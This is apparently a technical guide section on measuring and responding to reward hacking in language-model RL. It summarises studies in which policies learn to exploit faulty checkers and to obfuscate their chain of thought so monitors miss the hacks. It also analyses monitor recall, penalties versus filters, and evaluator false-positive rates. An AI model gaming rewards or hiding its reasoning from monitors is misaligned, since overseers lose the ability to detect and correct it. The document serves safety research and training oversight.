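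A monitor's recall can also depend heavily on whether the prompt requests the behavior. Duzan and Stickland planted the same irrelevant details either as a passing remark or with an instruction to act on the detail and conceal it. On everyday choices such as booking a flight, their monitor detected 62% of the resulting changes with the instruction and 16% without it, even though it was given the detail to look for. On a coding task, it detected 94% with the instruction and 93% without it. Recall measured on hacks that researchers requested in a prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on hacks that a policy learned from its reward.

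### What happened when the verdict became part of the reward

Anwar and colleagues followed monitor accuracy, hack rate and true pass rate over training in three main environments:

- In the coding environment, built from MBPP, the policy earned reward for passing the two visible tests.
- In the maths environment, the checker accepted either the correct answer or any negative number.
- In the formalisation environment, the policy translated theorems into Lean 4, a language for formal mathematics. Any translation that compiled earned reward, even one with no real content, and a judge model supplied the label by comparing it with the original statement.

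The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, trained with GRPO for 1,500, 2,000 and 1,000 steps. The monitor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. Anwar and colleagues made hacking easy for the policies to discover by first fine-tuning the coding policy on a few examples of test-hacking and by hinting at the loophole in the maths prompt. The hack rates therefore don't indicate how often ordinary training would produce hacks.

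The study compared four rewards. The first was the flawed task reward alone. The second added a bonus when the monitor did not flag the reasoning. The third added to the second a term for mutual information, a measure of how closely the output depends on the reasoning. The fourth replaced that term with a bonus for reasoning that led the monitor to the correct verdict. Computing this bonus requires true labels.

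| Environment and reward | Monitor accuracy | Hack rate | True pass rate | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, task only | 92% | 96% | 3% | 92–97% |
| Coding, task + monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% | 1–40% |
| Coding, + mutual information | 89% | 12% | 71% | 7–100% |
| Coding, + true labels | 94% | 5% | 79% | 0–100% |
| Maths, task only | 32% | 99% | 1% | 31–32% |
| Maths, task + monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% | 3–7% |
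| Maths, + mutual information | 94% | 1% | 19% | 0–100% |
| Maths, + true labels | 94% | 1% | 26% | 0–100% |
| Lean, task only | 16% | 85% | 14% | 1–19% |
| Lean, task + monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0–1% |
| Lean, + mutual information | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0–100% |
| Lean, + true labels | 81% | 6% | 32% | 0–100% |

The figures are averages over the last 100 steps, with three seeds for coding and maths and two for Lean. Anwar and colleagues report accuracy, not recall. The final column is calculated from the accuracy formula, assuming that accuracy and hack rate are based on the same labels. Recall is highest, at accuracy ÷ hack rate, if the monitor flagged every output that wasn't a hack, and lowest if it raised no false alarms.

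When the policy was rewarded for the monitor's approval in the coding environment, hacking fell over roughly the first 400 steps, then returned. By the end, the monitor missed at least 60% of the hacks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it missed about 97%. The policy still hacked less and wrote correct programs more often than under the task reward alone, but undetected hacks rose from at most 8% of all outputs to at least 43%. A team that evaluated only the checkpoint at step 400 would have missed the return of hacking.

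In the other two environments, the hack rate climbed more slowly with the monitor in the reward but still reached 97% in maths and 98% in Lean. The monitor then missed at least 93% of the maths hacks and 99% of the Lean ones.

### Falling accuracy without pressure on the reasoning

The maths and Lean policies became hard to monitor even when their reasoning had no effect on the reward. Under the task reward alone, the final monitor missed about two-thirds of the maths hacks and at least 81% of the Lean ones. Anwar and colleagues read samples in which the reasoning looked like genuine work but the answer exploited the flaw. They conclude that obfuscation can arise without optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

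The evidence for low recall at the end of training is strong, because almost every output was a hack, so accuracy was close to recall. The evidence that recall fell during training is weaker. The Lean experiment was repeated with Gemma-4-12B-IT, with results reported for the start and end of each run. Under the task reward alone, the hack rate rose from 6% to 83% and monitor accuracy fell from 73% to 17%.

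The monitor's accuracy could have fallen this way even if its recall and false-alarm rate never changed. With a constant recall of 5% and a constant false-alarm rate of 22%, its accuracy at the start, when 5.6% of outputs were hacks, would be 0.056 × 5% + 0.944 × 78%, or about 74%. At the end, when 83.2% were hacks, it would be 0.832 × 5% + 0.168 × 78%, or about 17%. The monitor might therefore have missed nearly all hacks from the beginning, when there were too few to have much effect on its accuracy. Measuring recall at each checkpoint would show whether it did.

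The comparison between rewards doesn't have this weakness. In the maths environment, the hack rate was 99% under the task reward and 97% when the monitor's verdict was added, so the mix of outputs can't explain the difference in recall, which was about 32% versus at most 7%.

### The information-theoretic explanation

Anwar and colleagues explain these failures with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are unrelated. They ask how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning, compared with the best guess it could make from the prompt alone. If Y is whether the output is a hack, Z the reasoning and X the prompt, then for the best possible monitor:

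0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning provides about hacking beyond what the prompt provides. If it is 0.02 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), the gain can't exceed √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

The reasoning may carry plenty of information about the output O without carrying any about hacking. The total splits into two parts:

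I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The second part covers everything else about the output. For example, reasoning might determine a program's variable names and structure without revealing whether the program handles only the visible tests. Useful monitoring therefore requires some dependence between reasoning and output, but that dependence isn't enough.

A real monitor also makes errors that the best possible monitor would not. Anwar and colleagues divide these into an information gap, where the monitor can't work out from the reasoning what the policy will do, and an elicitation error, where the monitor could work this out but misjudges whether the behaviour is a hack. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two in current models. Better instructions or a stronger monitor can reduce it, but neither can recover information that the reasoning doesn't contain.

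The theory also explains why the monitor's 92% accuracy on the coding policy is no evidence that the reasoning was informative. Under the task reward alone, 96% of outputs were hacks, so a monitor that flagged every output without reading it would have been right 96% of the time.

### The mutual-information reward

The third reward setting uses the 16 outputs that GRPO samples for each prompt. For each output, it compares two probabilities under the policy: the output's probability given its own reasoning, and its average probability given the reasoning from all 16 samples. Suppose there are only four samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the estimate is log(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.16. If the output were equally likely after every piece of reasoning, the estimate would be zero. Anwar and colleagues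 divide the estimate by the output's length, then scale and cap it. The method doesn't need labels or a definition of a hack.

It reduced hacking even though the monitor's approval was still part of the reward. The hack rate was 12% instead of 72% in coding, 1% instead of 97% in maths, and 26% instead of 98% in Lean. True pass rates also rose, but in all three environments they stayed below those of policies trained on the true reward. In Lean, about half of the outputs no longer compiled, and roughly 53% of those that compiled were still hacks.

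These hack rates are the most convincing part of the result because they come from output labels and don't depend on the monitor. The claim that the reward preserves monitorability is harder to assess. Only about one output in 80 in the maths runs was a hack, so a monitor that flagged nothing would have been 99% accurate. For the same reason, the actual monitor's 94% accuracy is compatible with any recall from 0% to 100%.

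Mutual information needs no labels, but it is an unreliable substitute for recall. Within runs that rewarded the monitor's approval, it followed monitor accuracy closely in coding and maths (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87), but not in Lean (−0.10). It is less reliable still for comparing runs. Anwar and colleagues write that adding the monitor to the reward lowered mutual information in all three environments, but their final figures show it slightly higher in coding (0.004 against 0.002) and Lean (0.023 against 0.019). In both environments, monitor accuracy was far lower when the monitor was part of the reward.

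Ratings of the reasoning's quality are no better a substitute. Anwar and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score the final policies' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (how completely it explains the answer). Legibility was between 3.9 and 4 for every policy, including those whose hacks the monitor almost always missed. In maths, coverage was 2.13 under the task reward and rose to 3.27 when the monitor's approval was added, but recall fell.

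A policy might learn to earn the mutual-information reward without becoming easier to monitor. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with a prompt explaining how the reward worked. About 1% of its outputs showed deliberate gaming, and the average estimate hardly changed. In a fourth environment, where the policy had to solve equations while the monitor predicted failure, the reward helped much less. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the reasoning, but revising the monitor's prompt almost fully restored its accuracy.

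### Missed hacks under a faulty reward

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports the recall figures that Anwar and colleagues omit. It covers three models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Nano) trained on three tasks, again without any reward for the monitor's verdict. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In the second, the prompt called for a fair comparison of two equally good responses, but the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the prompt called for correct code, but only programs that passed some tests and failed others earned a reward.

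By the end of training, the policies hacked on 59% to 100% of outputs, depending on the model and task, while controls trained on the true rewards hacked on 0% to 15%. GPT-5.6-luna, the stronger of two monitors, flagged 18% of the hacks on average.

| Task (three models) | Hack rate | Intervention-based g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging two responses | 93–100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
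| Coding | 59–67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

The reasoning mostly discussed the task as the prompt stated it, so the monitor had nothing to flag. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6-luna as the monitor raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.13, with the gain coming from the word-limit and coding tasks. On the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one. Running two monitors of different strength on the same outputs is a cheap way to learn whether a better monitor could help.

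The scores stayed low while the hack rate rose, rather than starting high and falling as the word "degrades" in the title suggests. Early checkpoints contain few hacks on which to measure recall, and the controls have almost none, so the experiment can't establish whether these policies' hacks were ever easy to detect. The results do show that recall can be low without pressure from a monitor.

These rewards are also more extreme than most real mistakes. A leaky test suite still rewards correct programs, but this coding reward gave them nothing. The effect can occur without an open contradiction between prompt and reward, however. Removing the word limit from the prompt lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.15 for one model and from 0.08 to 0.05 for another, but raised it from 0.23 to 0.37 for the third. Results also varied between seeds. In coding, GPT-OSS-20B's average score was 0.27, with a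 standard deviation of 0.27.

### Runs in which monitoring became easier or stayed easy

Training doesn't always make reasoning less revealing. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with ordinary RLVR for 800 steps. The reward depended only on answer correctness and format. At intervals, they planted hints in test questions and measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer.

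| Training data | Gain in g-mean², first 300 steps | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early in training, and training on instructions with checkable constraints helped most. Some combinations got worse. For example, after training on science questions, Qwen3-4B's scores fell substantially on code questions and on a test for deliberate underperformance. Monitorability did not reliably improve when problem-solving ability did.

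The early column somewhat overstates the effect, since Xiong and colleagues compared the highest score in the first 300 steps with the starting model's score. The highest of several noisy readings tends to exceed the first even if nothing has changed. Xiong and colleagues also left out tests in which the hint altered fewer than 5% of answers, so the set of tests can differ between checkpoints. But gains of 0.15 or more in two models are probably too large for noise alone to explain.

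These findings are compatible with the failures in the other experiments. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers and measured whether the reasoning revealed a hint. Anwar's team and the misspecified-reward researchers rewarded hacks and measured whether the reasoning revealed them. A policy's reasoning could come to mention hints in the prompt more often and still not mention a flaw in the reward.

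Duzan and Stickland tested released checkpoints from another team's runs, in which OLMo (7 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B were rewarded for hacking. They asked each checkpoint to write code with a library of its choice and mentioned an irrelevant fact about the library it usually chose, such as a complaint about how the maintainers treat contributors. The detection rate is the share of switches to a different library that the monitor correctly attributed to the influence of that fact.

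| OLMo checkpoint | Choices changed | Detected | GPT-OSS checkpoint | Choices changed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 75% | Before training | 77% | 88% |
| Step 20 | 28% | 75% | Step 200 | 64% | 93% |
| Step 100 | 28% | 42% | Step 350 | 68% | 94% |
| Step 480 | 33% | 50% | Step 400 | 59% | 92% |
| Step 1,000 | 19% | 33% | | | |
| Step 1,200 | 22% | 25% | | | |

Detection fell from 75% to 25% for OLMo and stayed between 88% and 94% for GPT-OSS. Duzan and Stickland call the OLMo trend suggestive because each checkpoint has few samples. The benchmark has 8 coding tasks and 11 such remarks. If Duzan and Stickland ran each combination of task and remark once, at most 19 choices would have changed at step 1,200, and the monitor would have detected about five of them. The 95% interval for the detection rate would then be roughly 11% to 47%.

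The remark also changed fewer of OLMo's choices as training went on, so the later detection rates may describe a different mix of cases. The GPT-OSS series stops at step 400, but OLMo's detection rate had already dropped to 42% by step 100, so the shorter series probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Model size or the details of the two training runs might. Both series show whether training on hacks made the reasoning less informative about an unrelated influence, and for GPT-OSS it apparently didn't. Neither series measures recall on hacks.

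### Training a policy to be easier to monitor

Fu and colleagues rewarded monitorability directly. Their training tasks included interventions such as hints, extra evidence, pressure to underperform and incentives to deceive. One language model checked, in separate calls, whether the output showed the target behaviour and whether the reasoning openly attributed that behaviour to the intervention. The policy earned 4 points if both were true, lost 2 if only one was, and earned nothing if neither was. Two alternative methods trained the policy to imitate a copy of itself that had received extra guidance on explaining the intervention's role.

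They applied the three methods to three models and evaluated each result with three monitors, on tasks from a separate benchmark. A score that multiplies corrected recall by specificity improved in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor. When the score used the lower bound on recall instead, it improved in 26. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small 3.2, where the two scores, out of 100, rose from 46 to 76 and from 37 to 62. For Qwen3.5-9B, some gains were below 0.1 points.

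The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one method raised Qwen3.5-4B's first score by 12.5 points and lowered its second by 6.2. Reporting only the first score would have suggested an improvement in recall that may not be real. Fu and colleagues used one training seed, and they tested neither policies under pressure to hide their reasoning nor hacks learned from a faulty reward.

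The researchers who studied misspecified rewards tested such hacks. After a first training run, they had a language model infer what the reward favoured from high-scoring and low-scoring outputs. They then trained a new policy from the beginning with this description in half the prompts, but updated the policy as if the description had been absent. The monitor's average recall rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also rose, including on controls that had learned the intended behaviour, so the average intervention-based score improved only from 0.13 to 0.37.

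The policies still hacked on 79% of outputs, compared with 87% before, so the method made hacks visible without removing most of them. Under Fu and colleagues' reward, a policy that deceives someone and admits it in its reasoning earns 4 points, while one that stays honest and doesn't commit to deception earns none. Training with this reward could therefore make deception more common as well as easier to detect, and neither of their scores would measure the increase.

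## What to do when the rate rises

A rise in the measured false-positive rate is a reason to investigate a training run before changing it. Faulty labels, a shift in the questions or chance can cause a rise, and some policies keep improving even when the evaluator's false-positive rate is close to 1.

### Checks before changing the run

The easiest check is to read the outputs that the evaluator approved but the reference labels mark as incorrect. If many of these outputs are correct, the reference labels are wrong, and the rise may disappear once the team fixes them. The team should then recompute the rate, keeping each question group's weight fixed across checkpoints to remove the composition effect. Rerunning the evaluator on stored outputs from the first checkpoint shows whether the evaluator has changed.

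If the rise remains, the team should draw new outputs from the same checkpoint and label those too. When the team investigates the worst of 20 checkpoints, it has picked that checkpoint partly because of chance, so the first estimate is probably too high. The second sample needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it tests a single checkpoint chosen in advance. Confirming a rise from 30% to 40% therefore takes about 353 wrong outputs per checkpoint, compared with about 670 for 20 planned checks.

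The next step is to read the wrong outputs that the evaluator now approves. A random sample of 30 is a reasonable start, because a feature behind 10% of the wrong approvals has a 96% chance of appearing in it at least once. The team notes which feature of each output seems to have won approval, then counts how often that feature occurred at earlier checkpoints. If it used to be rare and is now common, that suggests the policy has learned to trigger the error. If the sample instead contains 30 unrelated mistakes, each on a task with weak tests, that suggests gaps the team can repair one by one.

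What to do then depends mostly on true performance, which the team can estimate from the same labels.

| True accuracy | Likely situation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | The policy is learning the task despite the evaluator's errors | Continue, label more often and repair the faults found |
| Flat | The evaluator approves nearly everything, so the reward carries little information | Improve the evaluator or add trusted labels |
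| Falling | The reward favours wrong outputs over correct work | Stop, return to a checkpoint from before the fall and change the reward |

Even when accuracy is rising, there may be reason to stop training if the evaluator approves even a few dangerous errors, such as an agent deleting files to pass a test.

### Why a policy can improve with an FPR of 1

In their arithmetic runs, Egashira and colleagues tested training with the faulty checker but switching to an exact one at regular intervals. For the faults that had caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten mostly removed the plateau, and the policies learned the task after a delay. Yet in most cases the FPR on the faulty checker's steps still rose to 1.

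Both can be true because of how the reward is calculated. Once every answer contains "Certainly", the faulty checker approves all four answers to a question. Every advantage is then zero, so the faulty steps no longer change the policy. On every tenth step, the exact checker still separates right answers from wrong ones, so the policy learns from the true reward alone, but more slowly. Training doesn't remove the trigger word, because a correct answer can begin with "Certainly" too.

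With the "python" trigger, one exact step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, while one in two prevented it. This trigger usually came with made-up program output, so the faulty steps moved the policy toward wrong answers, and one exact step was not enough to offset nine of them.

Exact checking probably also becomes ineffective after a collapse. An exact checker rejects every answer in a group that contains no correct one, so the policy again learns nothing from that group. At the starting accuracy of about 20%, a group of four answers has a 60% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At Qwen's 0.6% accuracy after the collapse, the chance is 2.4%. With an exact check every second step, the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning before its accuracy fell that low.

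An FPR near 1 therefore occurred in runs that recovered and in runs that collapsed, and only the true accuracy distinguished them.

### What the responses cost

Stopping a run prevents further damage, and rolling back to an earlier checkpoint recovers abilities the policy has lost. Neither changes the reward, so a policy that resumes training under the same evaluator will probably learn the same errors again. Rolling back also discards anything useful the policy learned after that checkpoint.

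For a large developer, the main drawback of responding to a rise may be delay. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Security concerns prompted these decisions, not a measured FPR, but a pause of that length would be about as disruptive whatever the reason.

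OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A monitor with many false alarms would therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate work. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also now evaluates monitorability during training and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

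A stronger evaluator usually costs more per verdict. The strong grader in the rubric study, GPT-OSS-120B, costs much more to run than the weak one, and Mahmoud and colleagues give this as one reason developers still often choose weak graders. A mid-sized model such as GPT-OSS-20B may be good enough. Before training, it agreed with their reference panel on 90.4% of medical criteria and 90.8% of scientific criteria, compared with 92.1% in both fields for the 120B model. But agreement before training is a poor predictor of agreement later in training, and they didn't train a policy with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader.

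Some improvements take little effort. When a question has a definite answer, a judge that answers it before scoring is much less likely to accept wrong answers. Hidden tests or stricter answer formats close many gaps in checkers. None of these helps if the reward leaves out something important, as the medical rubrics did.

Mixing in trusted labels is useful when nobody can fix the evaluator. Egashira and colleagues' exact checker took few resources to run, but human labeling takes many hours. Having people label one step in ten of a 500-step run, at 256 verdicts per step, requires 50 × 256 = 12,800 verdicts. At three minutes each, that would take 640 hours, and labeling every second step would take 3,200.

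### Penalising or discarding what a monitor flags

A team can also act on a monitor's flags during training. An open-source benchmark includes a test of this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. A function called run_tests() graded each program, but a policy could define its own run_tests() and replace the real tests. The untrained policy hacked or tried to hack on 0.09% of its attempts. After 200 steps with no intervention, trained policies hacked on about 79% of test problems.

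The developers compared two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of each flagged output, while a filter removes flagged outputs from the update. With an exact monitor, the penalty left almost no hacking and the filter left 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than policies trained without the loophole.

Inaccurate monitors also worked surprisingly well as penalties. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) classified only about 80% of training outputs correctly, yet using it as a penalty held the hacking rate at 0% in all three runs. When the probe was used as a filter, one of the three policies learned to hack. A judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged 85–95% of the hacks. It gave some protection as a penalty, while two of the three runs that used it as a filter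 ended in hacking.

False alarms reduced the policies' coding ability. Policies trained with less accurate monitors tended to solve fewer problems, and the correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.83 for filters and 0.75 for penalties. But accuracy didn't reliably predict hacking. When the developers flipped 10% of the exact monitor's verdicts, one penalty run learned to hack, even though the altered monitor was more accurate than the probe.

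The size of the penalty explains that failure. A correctly formatted program earned 0.5, a program that passed earned another 3, and the penalty was also 3, so a hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor flagged it. With 90% of hacks flagged, the average was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that failed. Most honest programs fail on hard problems, so hacking still increased the expected reward there.

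That calculation ignores false alarms, which lower the reward for honest failures as well. Including them, hacking pays less than honest failure only if:

penalty × (recall − false-alarm rate) > extra reward for an undetected hack

The extra reward here is 3. With a monitor that has 90% recall and 10% false alarms, the penalty must exceed 3 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.75. If recall falls to 50%, the penalty must exceed 7.5. A penalty that works early in a run can therefore become too small as the policy learns to evade the monitor, and raising it means each false alarm takes away more reward.

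Filters can also fail by removing too much. In one run, the policy's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge, which was much less accurate on long responses, began flagging nearly everything. The few outputs left to train on were almost all hacks that the judge had missed. A team that filters outputs should log the share removed and stop if it climbs sharply.

These results come from one small model and one loophole. They suggest that penalties stop hacks better than filters do, but three runs per setting are too few to estimate either method's failure rate reliably.

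### The case for and against training on monitor verdicts

A team might train on a monitor's verdicts because unpunished hacks continue to earn reward. In the benchmark, even a poor monitor could often prevent a policy from learning to hack. But the policy may instead learn to evade the monitor, as in the experiments where recall collapsed once the monitor's approval became part of the reward. The team would then have more undetected hacks and a less effective monitor.

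How well a monitor works depends heavily on what it reads. The benchmark's developers had switched off the policy's separate reasoning, so the policy had no chain of thought to disguise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that a chain of thought may contain information that training explicitly rewards outputs for hiding, such as an intention to misbehave. The advantage of reading the chain of thought depends on leaving the reasoning out of the reward.

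OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 keep monitoring separate from the reward. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their environments, but says automated graders should not have access to the chain of thought. It also recommends a live monitor with high recall that can alert staff and automatically pause a run.

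Keeping the chain of thought away from graders takes care, and OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen it in some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI also reports, in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully.

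These findings are reassuring about ordinary training and accidental exposure. They don't cover runs that deliberately reward a monitor's approval of the reasoning, where the evidence from small models is much more worrying. For now, it makes sense to penalise hacks that are visible in outputs and actions, and to monitor the reasoning only to find problems for people to investigate.

Even that use creates some selection, because only runs in which the monitor raised no alert continue. But discarding two or three runs puts far less pressure on the reasoning than grading the 100,000 or more outputs of a full run.

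### Warning signals between labelled checkpoints

Labels are expensive, so a team may want a cheaper signal to tell it when to collect more. For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs neither a panel nor a grader. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable those responses are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

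gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative because a response written to satisfy a rubric is more probable when the rubric is present. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.80 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, giving a gap of −0.20. If later training raises the first figure to −0.65 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.05, and the policy now behaves much the same with or without the rubric.

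In each of four runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's reward over training (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when that reward peaked. The training grader's reward peaked at or near the end of every run. Under the weak graders, the gap therefore showed when to stop training, which the training reward did not.

Any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the high correlations are limited evidence. The agreement between the peaks is better evidence, although 100 steps is a wide margin when the medical runs lasted only about 450. The gap also can't measure anything the rubric omits. Under the strong medical grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

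A different approach is to change the output and see whether the evaluator's score survives. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite each output five times with a different format and five times with different content. They then calculate how much of the judge's score depends on format:

format share = loss from changing format ÷ (loss from changing format + loss from changing content)

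If turning bullet points into paragraphs lowers a response's score by 3 points and changing its content lowers it by 1, the format share is 0.75, above the paper's threshold of 0.6. The paper's full system combines this test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between judge and human scores and one that identifies correct answers with invalid reasoning.

Akter and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3 models at ten checkpoints per run. The system gave its first warning a median of three checkpoints before the trained policy's win rate with human raters fell below half. They say it needs no human labels after calibration, but tracking the correlation with human scores seems to require new labels at each checkpoint.

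The headline results are 74.2% precision (the share of flags that were right) and 78.6% recall, which match the best of eight combinations of task and judge. In the comparison of the system's components, the full system's scores are closer to the average, at 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall.

The main weakness for tracking false positives is that the format test can miss convincing errors that don't depend on format. Alone, it caught only 11–18% of confident fabrications, sycophantic agreement and invented citations. All three detectors together caught 71–75%, mostly because of the human scores. Akter and colleagues validated the system only for judges that stay fixed during training.

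Comparing each prompt's scores at successive checkpoints can show where a problem begins. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) labels a transition between checkpoints as reward hacking if the learned reward rises while an outside judge's score falls, and as collapse if both fall. In 3 of 12 training settings, checkpoint averages showed no hacking transition even though individual prompts did.

Abahana also trained a classifier to predict these transitions from measurements taken beforehand. Its AUC was 0.821, but its precision was only 16.7%. The published figures imply about 38 hacking transitions among 576 test cases. The classifier raised about 180 flags, 150 of which were false alarms. The random split also put transitions from the same prompts and runs in both the training and test data, so results on a new run could be worse.

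Noise may account for many of the transitions. In the most aggressive setting, the reward and the judge's score both moved on 120 of the 256 transitions: both rose on 26, both fell on 27, the reward rose while the judge's score fell on 37, and the reward fell while the judge's score rose on 30. Random movement would often produce a split this even.

The classifier relied most on the judge's previous score, and a response that happened to score high will tend to score lower next time even without further training. A team using this method should first compare two samples from the same checkpoint to see how many "hacking" transitions appear when the policy hasn't changed. Abahana recommends using the classifier's warnings to decide which prompts and checkpoints to review, not to certify a run. The policies were only about the size of GPT-2.

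### Rules for held-out evaluators

A held-out evaluator stops being an independent check once its verdicts influence the policy. If those verdicts enter the reward, the policy can learn to exploit the evaluator's errors.

Choosing checkpoints has a similar effect. Suppose 20 checkpoints have the same true accuracy, and the held-out estimate for each has an independent standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 5.6 points too high. Anyone who selects that checkpoint and uses the same estimate will report an improvement that doesn't exist. Systematic errors make this worse. If the evaluator tends to accept a certain trick, selection favours the checkpoints that use it most.

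The influence can also be indirect. A team might rewrite the training judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the held-out evaluator, or train the judge on the held-out evaluator's reasoning. The training judge may then share the held-out evaluator's errors, and a policy that fools one may fool both. Four rules prevent most of this:

- Use one set of labels for decisions such as early stopping and another for the final measurement.
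- Keep the prompts and labels for the final measurement away from anyone who tunes the reward.
- Record each time someone consults the held-out results and what they changed afterwards.
- If a held-out evaluator has influenced a decision, treat it as a development tool and find another for the final measurement.

A team can use the self-internalization gap to choose when to stop training and still have an unused panel to measure the result.

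### Testing a replacement on stored outputs

Stored, labelled outputs from every checkpoint make it easy to compare possible replacements for the evaluator. Each version of the evaluator judges the same outputs, and the results form a grid. In this invented example, each cell gives the FPR followed by the approval rate on correct outputs.

| Evaluator (invented numbers) | Outputs from step 0 | Outputs from step 200 | Outputs from step 400 |
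|---|---|---|---|
| A: the training judge | 25% / 90% | 45% / 91% | 70% / 92% |
| B: the same model with a stricter prompt | 12% / 60% | 22% / 61% | 35% / 60% |
| C: a larger model | 15% / 88% | 18% / 88% | 21% / 87% |

Each row shows how one evaluator performs as the policy changes, and each column compares the evaluators on identical outputs. At step 400, judge B has half of judge A's FPR, but it also rejects many more correct outputs. Its J is 0.25, barely better than A's 0.22, while C has a J of 0.66. With 500 labelled outputs per checkpoint, the grid needs 1,500 labels, no matter how many evaluators the team adds.

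The test that makes judge C look like an excellent replacement is biased in its favour, because the stored outputs come from a policy trained against judge A. Training made the errors that A misses common, and tended to remove the errors that only C would miss because A did not reward them. The stored outputs may therefore contain very few of the errors that a policy would learn if it were trained against C.

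To find those errors, the team has to train against C. The team can start a short pilot run from the untrained policy, with C as the reward, and label the new outputs.

| Evaluator (invented numbers) | Outputs from step 200 of the pilot run |
|---|---|
| A | 30% / 90% |
| B | 18% / 62% |
| C | 38% / 89% |

C's FPR was 18% on stored outputs from step 200, but it is 38% on outputs from the pilot, the run that C itself rewarded. The fair comparison is with A's 45% at the same step of the run that A rewarded. C is still better, but by 7 points instead of the 27 in the grid. On the pilot's outputs, C has a higher FPR than A because these errors developed under C's reward.

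The team should start labeling early in the pilot and repeat it often, since the arithmetic checker's FPR approached 1 within 50 steps. A pilot that shows no problem is only limited reassurance, because in Liu and colleagues' experiments the scores from the deceptive strategy rose sharply only after 700 steps or more. The full run therefore needs its own labels.
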